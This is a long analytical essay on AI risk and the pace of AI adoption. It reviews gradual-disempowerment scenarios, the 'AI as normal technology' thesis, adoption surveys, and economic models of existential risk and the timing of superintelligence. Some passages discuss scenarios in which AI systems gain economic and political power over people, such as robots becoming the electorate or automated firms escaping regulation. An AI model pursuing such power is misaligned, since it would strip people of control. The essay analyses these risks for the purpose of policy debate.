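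Voters may be better placed than owners, because a vote does not depend on having money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, argues that the protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That power depends on officials obeying election results, and it would shrink if AI systems could vote. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and then the majority of the electorate. Legislators could prevent that by never giving robots the vote.

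The courts offer less protection under present rules. In Critch's story, nobody can win an antitrust case against the automated companies, because the legal test is harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods. Legislators could write a different test, but they would have to do so before the companies became powerful enough to ignore it.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* underrates public resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and treats people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier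 to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

Jedlička is right that a peaceful, uniform decline is improbable. But the machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is most likely to work early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Uneven adoption could help by leaving some countries as examples of another way to live, but it could also leave the most automated countries with the strongest armies.

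### What slowness buys

All of these writers think speed adds to the danger. Christiano expects both of his stories to go worse if progress is fast, though several years of warning would not reassure him. Critch notes that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to step in than one that machines fight in minutes. Davidson goes further and treats a gradual transition as a reason to deal with the problem later, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have capable AI to help them respond.

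Whether waiting makes sense depends on how long people keep the power to act. In the earlier calculation, a flaw had only about a 1 percent chance of surviving ten years of six-month rounds of correction. Suppose instead that each round's chance of fixing the flaw starts at one in five but halves every two years as people lose influence. The flaw's chance of surviving ten years is then about 19 percent, and even unlimited time would lower that only to about 18 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people on this side of the debate care so much about acting early.

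According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegating work to machines becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means of revising that delegation. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can take back control, but a government that hands over its tax system may be unable to do so if it has dismissed every official who understands it.

Gradual change can make that loss hard to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. In the first stage, AI seems to be making people better at their jobs. Rising wages may reinforce that impression. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

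Good results can also hide a loss of skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms that replace junior staff with AI save money immediately but stop producing the experts who would later check the AI's work. Successful repairs can hide danger too. Christiano points out that people who deal well with small failures may never experience the medium-sized failure that would have persuaded them to take expensive action.

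In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit describes researchers who agree that AI could reduce people's economic importance but will not extend the argument to culture or the state. This may be true of some critics, but it does not answer Davidson, who addressed all three. By contrast, the forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) considers whether public understanding has already declined too far for people to recognise the problem and organise a response.

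Measurement could provide a warning even if nobody felt worse off. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of economic output AI produces, the share of major company decisions it makes, and the complexity of new laws. They list as an open research question how far each could rise before people could no longer reverse it.

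## The case that adoption is gradual and correctable

In April 2025, two weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay with almost the opposite forecast. They accept that AI could change society as much as electricity did, but they expect the large effects to take decades. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

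*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about the long chain of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. They don't use "normal" to mean minor. A laboratory can announce a much better model tomorrow, but in their account the benefits and harms come when people use it. Before that, somebody has to build a product, customers have to learn what it is good for, and organisations may have to rearrange their work or wait for a law to change. People can notice a problem and intervene at any of these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast research moves than about how people use the results.

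They call this a median forecast and give no probabilities. It is also partly a recommendation, since some of the constraints they expect to slow adoption are rules that people would have to choose to keep.

Narayanan repeated his forecast that adoption will take decades, rather than months or years, in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Mounk recalled a failed prediction from 2017, when a man who is now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

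### Why adoption takes time

Electric power is the standard example of gradual adoption. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, examines why American factories then took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

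A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Each machine took its power from a shaft through a belt, so owners built upwards and packed the machines close together. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved some money but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheap single-storey buildings, and run only the ones they needed.

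Redesigning a factory around electric motors meant a new building, new wiring, trained electricians and managers who could plan production differently. An owner with a sound steam plant had little reason to scrap it. Productivity growth in American manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s.

Narayanan uses this history as an analogy for AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. Many companies have not done even that much. TechTarget's *Businesses have AI tools. Why aren't employees using them?* cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 25 percent of organisations had moved 40 percent or more of their AI projects into production.

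Safety rules and liability also slow adoption. A doctor who follows bad advice from a machine can face a malpractice suit, and regulators must clear many medical devices before they can be sold. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often just to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, Bruce (2026) asked hospital technology chiefs which uses of AI they still refuse to allow.

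Gradual adoption can keep the number of victims small. Suppose ten million people could adopt a product that seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, and regulators notice the problem after 100 cases.

- If adoption takes 40 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, regulators notice when **about 1 percent** of people have adopted. If a law then takes five years, the product has harmed about 170 people by the time it takes effect.
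- If the climb takes 4 years, regulators notice at **about 10 percent**. By the time the law takes effect, the product has harmed about 3,100 people.

The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use and that somebody traces the cases to their cause. But some faults appear only at scale. A trading program that sells whenever prices fall has little effect when one bank uses it, so early adopters would see nothing wrong, but if every bank uses it they may all sell at once.

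Even cautious professions can miss an ordinary fault. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples (also discussed by Batabyal, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) is a program from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of about 27,700 patients at one American medical centre. The program missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18 percent of all hospital stays. The fault was fixable, but by the time outsiders found it, hundreds of hospitals were already using the program.

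### Earlier inventions

The business scholar Amar Bhidé (2021) argues in *Note on Productive Knowledge* that transformative products come from a long accumulation of ideas rather than a single leap, which is a broader historical reason to expect gradual change. George Cayley worked out the principle of the fixed-wing aircraft in 1809, but the Wright brothers did not make their first powered flight until 1903. In between, inventors tried gliders, steam engines and propellers, and one of them, Otto Lilienthal, broke his neck in a glider crash. Early cars were expensive, broke down often and sold mainly to rich enthusiasts.

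Bhidé argues that innovation has become "massively multiplayer" since about the 1920s. A new product now depends on engineers, financiers, managers, standard-setters and customers all taking a chance on it. Many people can therefore refuse it or demand changes, though this is an inference from Bhidé's account, which is about innovation in general and not the dangers of AI.

The airship shows how gradual adoption can make a technology easier to abandon. Count Zeppelin's airline carried more than 10,000 passengers before the First World War, and in the 1930s his company's airships crossed the Atlantic on a regular schedule. In 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people on board. The company retired its other passenger airship a month later, and long-distance airship travel ended. Stopping would have been much harder if cities and businesses had already relied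 on thousands of airships.

Inventing the airplane took up most of the century between Cayley and the Wrights, so that period is little evidence of how fast people adopt a machine that already works. Bhidé also warns that no test can reliably predict how a new driverless vehicle will perform over the long term. People discover the faults that tests miss by using the product, which is safe enough only if the early accidents are survivable.

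Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured adoption more systematically in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They collected data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries, and used the shape of each country's usage curve to estimate when the technology first arrived there. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag shortened over time, from more than a century for early steamships to around fifteen years for personal computers.

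The 45-year average is therefore a poor forecast for AI. It includes the time old machines took to reach countries far from where they were invented, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot on the day it is released. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) offers better support for Narayanan and Kapoor. It found that newer technologies reached poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew.

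### How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes the same distinction with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, which were a large improvement. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

The guide is less convincing on the number of users. It concludes that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it, because it took about two months to reach 100 million users but roughly another year to reach 200 million. Growth then picked up. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. Few products have spread so widely in a little over three years, although a weekly user may have made only one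 minor request that week.

Businesses have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks, and until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, including work such as marketing and accounts. On this broader question the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). The jump from about 10 to 18 percent between the two series, within a few weeks, came from the change in the question.

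Adoption seemed to stall in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the Census answers by employment, so that larger companies counted for more, and found that the share using AI had fallen one percentage point to 11 percent. A separate survey found that 12.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2025, only slightly more than the 12.1 percent of a year earlier. The later rise on the new Census question suggests that the pause was brief.

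The Census figures rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If adoption follows a logistic curve, that implies it would take roughly 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Answers to the older, narrower question imply about 8 years. At the 12-year pace, a law that was started when 22 percent of firms used AI and took five years would take effect when about 65 percent did. That is much better than the 96 percent in the four-year case, but the margin is still not comfortable.

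Electric motors took about 30 years on the same calculation, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for motors is based on the share of factory power that came from electricity, whereas the Census counts a firm as an AI user even if one employee occasionally drafts an advertisement with it. AI adoption would look slower if it were measured by how much work AI is used for. Narayanan cites survey evidence that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

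More recent surveys show a similar gap. The investment blog post *High hopes* summarises a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's own training programme for small businesses, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a third survey, also of small American firms.

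| Source | Any use | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|
| *High hopes* | 69% of firms use AI | 7% report more than five hours of use a week |
| The Tribune | 86% of firms use AI | 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations |
| PYMNTS | 88% of firms have tried AI | 44% use it frequently |

These percentages are far above the Census Bureau's 22 percent because the surveys reach different firms and ask different questions. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 66 percent of small firms use AI, up from 23 percent in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. Trends within a single survey are more informative than comparisons between surveys, and nearly all these trends show rising use. The four-country survey found that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in about a year.

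So far the economic effects are small. Executives in that survey estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3 percent over three years, though they expected a further 1.4 percent over the next three. Those averages reflect gains at a minority of firms. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey, 89 percent of firms had seen no effect on productivity, and 60 percent expected none in the next three years. Small American firms were more positive in the PYMNTS survey, where 44 percent called AI's financial impact mostly or completely positive and 27 percent had noticed none.

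Few small firms have handed whole tasks over to AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the owners who used AI relied on standalone chatbots, but only 18 percent used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). Sixty-three percent of these owners used AI every day, so frequent use does not require much reorganisation.

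These figures don't show how long the whole transition will take. Broad, shallow use with little effect on productivity would be expected early in a thirty-year transition, but a ten-year transition could look much the same at this stage. The factories David studied had also gained little from electricity by 1905.

### Where gradual adoption may not help

Average adoption rates can hide very fast adopters, most obviously the AI companies themselves. When about a fifth of American firms reported using AI at all, Anthropic said that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research. If AI research is what brings about a fast transition, that transition could be completed while dentists and builders were still slowly adopting chatbots.

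Narayanan and Kapoor first responded to the prospect of recursive self-improvement by arguing that better AI design would not remove obstacles outside the AI, such as the need for real-world data, customers and legal permission. They now give self-improvement more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced on open-ended research tasks. These results are useful evidence about the agents of mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the trials as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

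Attackers are another exception. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need committee approval, staff training or insurance. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month and agreed that an attacker can skip the slow work of adoption. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that society can become more resilient by spreading its defences across many organisations, and that this will work better than trying to stop anyone from getting dangerous AI. Nuclear non-proliferation works to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but they see no comparable physical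 bottleneck for AI.

They may be right about that, but resilience requires adoption too. Hospitals, water companies and town councils would have to install better defences, and they are some of the slowest organisations to change. In this case slow adoption makes the danger worse, because attackers can use this year's AI against ten-year-old defences. Narayanan and Kapoor do support giving defenders a head start, for example by letting outsiders test a model before its release.

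Another objection is that every earlier technology needed people to adopt it. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, hire electricians and found rival companies. AI that could do most office work might do all of those things itself, and an AI that could take over an existing job would need much less reorganisation. New companies built around AI could also replace old ones without waiting for them to change. *AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI will be like earlier technologies, because the effects may not stay gradual.

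Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people would still hold the power to permit or forbid. In their essay, they expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human jobs as AI does more of the work. The title of Narayanan's interview with Klein (2026), *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summarises the argument: however clever an AI system is, it cannot sign a contract or run a power station unless somebody lets it. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, is sceptical because Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who approves whatever the AI recommends is still a human adopter, but does little to restrain it.

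The guide states that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external" to them. The forecast of gradual adoption therefore depends on people keeping such limits, as the guide recommends. Licensing laws, liability and human sign-off will slow adoption only for as long as legislators and companies keep them. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe works against all of these limits, and legislators may give in to it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticise some existing limits, including resistance to self-driving cars that they regard as safer than human drivers. Some of the institutional reforms they want would speed up adoption.

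Finally, gradual adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but they may not use it. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The following year, when few motorists depended on it, lead poisoning killed several workers at a New Jersey refinery. A government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban, and the United States did not prohibit leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

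Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology can also be slow to correct problems with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An institution that takes thirty years to replace its computers may take as long to replace a bad AI system. In terms of the earlier formula, this slowness helps only if it lengthens the climb, T, by more than it lengthens the response time, R.

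Correcting mistakes also requires someone to look for them. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. Most of those uses are surely harmless, and a small firm doesn't need a compliance department to write advertisements with AI. But the uses are growing faster than the rules, and 42 percent of the firms using AI now rely on it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18 percent in 2024.

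## The case that delay carries its own risk

A society that takes fifty extra years to develop a technology still faces other dangers during those years. Its nuclear weapons stay on alert, and its people keep dying from diseases that the new technology might have cured. The extra time may give the society many more chances to correct mistakes, but the delay is worthwhile only if it removes more danger than people face while they wait.

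### State risk and step risk

State risk builds up with time. If the chance of a war that ends civilisation is 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A society in that position should want to get out of it quickly.

Step risk comes from the change itself. Suppose switching on a new kind of machine has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. Switching it on in 2060 instead of 2030 leaves the chance at 2 percent, unless somebody uses the thirty years to make the machine safer.

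Nuclear weapons brought both kinds of danger. Before the first test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. That was a step risk that ended moments after the test, while the risk of nuclear war has been accumulating ever since.

Arguments for speed sometimes confuse the risk that builds up over time with the risk of taking each step. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. Moving faster does reduce the risk that builds up between steps, but developers still have to take all ten steps, and each carries its own risk.

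### Growing out of danger

The most detailed argument for speed comes from an economist and a former OpenAI researcher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how faster technological progress affects existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They begin with pure state risk. Each level of technology has its own hazard, a chance of catastrophe per year, and society passes through the levels in order. The total risk is then

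total risk = sum over all levels of (hazard per year × years spent at that level)

and the chance of surviving for good is e^(-total risk). Moving faster reduces the years spent at each level and leaves the hazards alone, so it can only lower the total.

This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through an acceleration would see the yearly danger rise sooner and might conclude that the acceleration was making them less safe, but they would also leave the dangerous levels sooner. The one exception is if the hazard never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly. The total hazard is then infinite and catastrophe is certain, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

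In this model, a society that stops advancing for good will eventually be destroyed if its yearly hazard stays at any level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

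None of this gives a reason to expect higher levels of technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that technology makes societies richer, and richer societies can spend more on safety. In their main example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they instead consume half and spend the rest on safety, the hazard is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A society that doubled its capacity and kept its consumption the same could therefore halve its original hazard.

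Poor societies would be unlikely to give up consumption for safety, since extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a middling estimate, at which doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar by about 65 percent. The hazard then rises while society is too poor to care much about safety and falls once it is rich enough, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar theory about pollution. Economists call this shift a "pivot to safety". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tradeoff in moving faster, which is that each year may be more dangerous but people face fewer dangerous years.

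The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year for today. The hazard peaks around the middle of this century and then declines, and the chance of surviving for good, counting from now, is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe, people would have been safer without it. The simulated hazard also declines slowly after its peak. In the long run it falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think the next 20 to 100 will be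 decisive. He noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years.

The safe future in the simulation is also heavily regulated. Technology would allow consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, but in the long run people let it grow by only 0.8 percent and put the rest into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly reject using their paper as an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

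### Where the argument breaks down

The argument depends on governments responding to danger, and it can fail completely if they don't. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1+t)^2, where t is the time since the start.

- If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, total risk adds up to 2, and the chance of surviving is **about 14 percent**.
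- If technology grows as (1+t)^1.5, total risk is infinite, and the chance of surviving is **zero**.

Treaties may be a real example, since negotiators do not agree faster when research speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They conclude that slowing down lowers total risk only if the policy failure is bad enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

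Rivalry could produce such a failure. A commenter in the same 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a country is. The United States is several times richer than it was in 1949 and still keeps thousands of nuclear warheads. The comparison with pollution is also weak. A country that cleans its air gets most of the benefit, but preventing human extinction benefits everyone, so each country may prefer to let others pay for it.

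Society may also realise too late that growth is adding to the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if the values of powerful AI systems become fixed before people realise this, nobody may take the precautions that the Kuznets curve relies on. In some versions of the model, even good policy is not enough. Aschenbrenner conceded in his original 2020 paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

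The theorem also applies only when everything speeds up together, including both vaccines and the tools for engineering viruses. An AI company that doubles the pace of its own research does not double the pace at which courts, treaties and safety methods improve, so the theorem offers little guidance on whether the company should do so.

### A small model of speed

Putting both kinds of risk into one formula makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Say that society climbs v levels of technology a year, and that the hazard per year is

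d + b·v^n

Here d is the state risk, which is there even if nothing changes. The second term is the step risk: b is its size at a speed of one level a year, and n sets how sharply it rises with speed. Crossing one level takes 1/v years, so the total risk of crossing it is

d/v + b·v^(n-1)

If n is 1, each new experiment carries its own risk, regardless of what else is going on. The step risk per level is then b at any speed, while the state risk shrinks as v rises, so faster is always safer. Without state risk, speed would not matter, and people could only choose how far to go. The economist Charles Jones used that assumption in a model of technology as Russian roulette.

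If n is 2, doubling the speed makes each experiment twice as dangerous, perhaps because the same few inspectors have to check them all. If d is 0.001, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today's hazard, and b is 0.1, the safest speed is 0.1 levels a year, or ten years per level, and the total risk per level is 0.02. The total rises to 0.101 at either one level a year, where nearly all of it is step risk, or 0.01 levels a year, where nearly all of it is state risk. If twenty such levels lay between the present and safety, the chance of catastrophe would be about 33 percent at the safest speed and 87 percent at either of the others.

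Changing the inputs moves the answer a long way:

| n | d | b | Safest time per level | Total risk per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.2 years | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 year | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.8 years | 0.009 |

Someone who thinks nuclear war and engineered plagues are likely has a high d and should want to move faster, while someone who expects a new AI system to be very dangerous at today's pace has a high b and should want to slow down. A larger n makes speeds above one level a year more dangerous, but it also makes speeds below that safer, which is why the safest speed is higher in the last row than in the first.

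Nobody has measured n for AI. It should be above 1 if people find flaws at a fixed pace however many new systems arrive. It could be below 1 if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring sewage for new diseases, which works equally well whether there is one risky laboratory or ten. Protective equipment can't be shared in this way because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can make acceleration safer even for some values of n above 1, but they admit that their model exaggerates how far safety measures can be shared.

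In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that the safest rate can be finite if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed. 2PM nevertheless concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." In that case, speeding up reduces risk for a society below the safest speed but increases it for one already above it.

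### When should people now alive want superintelligence?

Jones later found that even enormous wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. Longer life is the main benefit in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks when a superintelligence should be launched if only the interests of people who already exist count. He compares the decision to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

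His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a yearly risk of death of about 0.07 percent, and they can expect roughly 1,400 more years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching gives people more years on average whenever

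(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The benefit does not have to be so extravagant. If success added only 20 years, launching would still be better at any risk below 33 percent.

Bostrom next asks how long a delay, if any, is worthwhile. Waiting could make the launch safer, but it also gives people more time to die of something else. If the risk that the launch kills everyone is low to begin with, the best choice is usually to launch at once. Suppose instead that this risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by 10 percent of its remaining value each year. The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it lowers the risk by five percentage points, while the chance of dying during that year is 2.5 percent. The gains get smaller as the risk falls, and waiting stops being worthwhile after about nine years, when the risk is still around 19 percent.

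The best delay depends heavily on the other assumptions. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| How people value the future | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
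| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| As above, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Delay is most useful when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves nothing when there is hardly any. The last column is the least stable, since a 3 percent discount rate changes its result from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years. Anyone who believes safety research is slow should therefore be wary of taking a launch date from the model.

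The delays are too short because Bostrom simplifies by giving everybody the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. His own figure of 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. The rate is that low because most people are far from the end of their lives. At 0.8 percent, waiting in the example above would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, instead of 19. The right threshold is somewhere in between, because today's population would age during the wait.

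The average also hides conflicts of interest. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds, but a 90-year-old probably doesn't. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would make the best date earlier, since the old, sick and poor tend to have less to lose. He considers the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, which would make the date later, but rejects it. He also thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years if people became confident that a medical breakthrough, achieved without superintelligence, would soon reduce age-related decline by 90 percent.

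In Bostrom's later models, the best time for a delay is often after a sufficiently capable system exists but before its full release, because researchers can then test the actual system instead of guessing about it. He expects safety work to go unusually fast for the first months and slow down after a year or so. Under many starting assumptions, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some cases it is worth speeding up beforehand to reach the period of fast safety work sooner. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

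Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If governments impose it too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes with little public oversight. Computing power and better algorithms might build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The pause might also become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but not much of a reason to reject one.

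### People who do not exist yet

The obvious objection to Bostrom's calculation is that superintelligence would affect far more people than those now alive. The calculation treats 8 billion deaths from old age as about as bad as 8 billion deaths from a failed launch, apart from the timing, even though only the failed launch would leave no descendants.

Including future generations changes the best launch date considerably. For them, the background danger is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, rather than the chance that a particular person dies. Suppose that chance is 0.1 percent a year and, as in Bostrom's example, a 50 percent launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. To give humanity the best chance of survival, people would have to wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is below 1 percent. If the background danger were 1 percent a year, the wait would be about 17 years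 and the risk at launch about 9 percent.

In the small model, Bostrom's restriction to existing people makes d 25 times larger, because ordinary deaths then count towards it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by decades about when to launch it, if only one of them counts just existing people. Longer waits bring back the case for haste even when future generations count, because state risk threatens them too. Deaths from cancer today don't harm those generations, but they would lose everything if a nuclear war ended civilisation during the delay.

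Bostrom originally planned to analyse the question from the point of view of reducing existential risk as well, but left that analysis out to keep the paper short. He warns that anyone choosing a date would need to consider existential risk. In earlier work, he showed that even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

Some philosophers think nobody is wronged by never being born, and would give these future people little or no weight. But even on that view, existing people have interests beyond their own survival. Most grandparents would presumably accept some extra risk of dying before the launch if it made their grandchildren safer. Bostrom replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. These preferences may cancel out within families, but his reply does not address people who care about humanity continuing after everyone they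 know is dead.

### Adopting late, in a crisis

Delay is also risky for a single institution when others adopt the technology first. A government office that refuses to use a new technology still has to deal with companies, criminals and foreign states that use it. The office may hold out for years, then discover in an emergency that it cannot do its job without the technology. It would then have to adopt the technology within weeks, when it could have spent a decade trying it out.

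Many American unemployment offices were still running software several decades old when the pandemic closed businesses in 2020 and new claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Several states hurriedly bought online identity checks, which some genuine claimants could not get through. Federal auditors later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. The old software was only part of the cause, because Congress had also created a new benefit with very weak checks, and officials had no time to test either the rules or the software.

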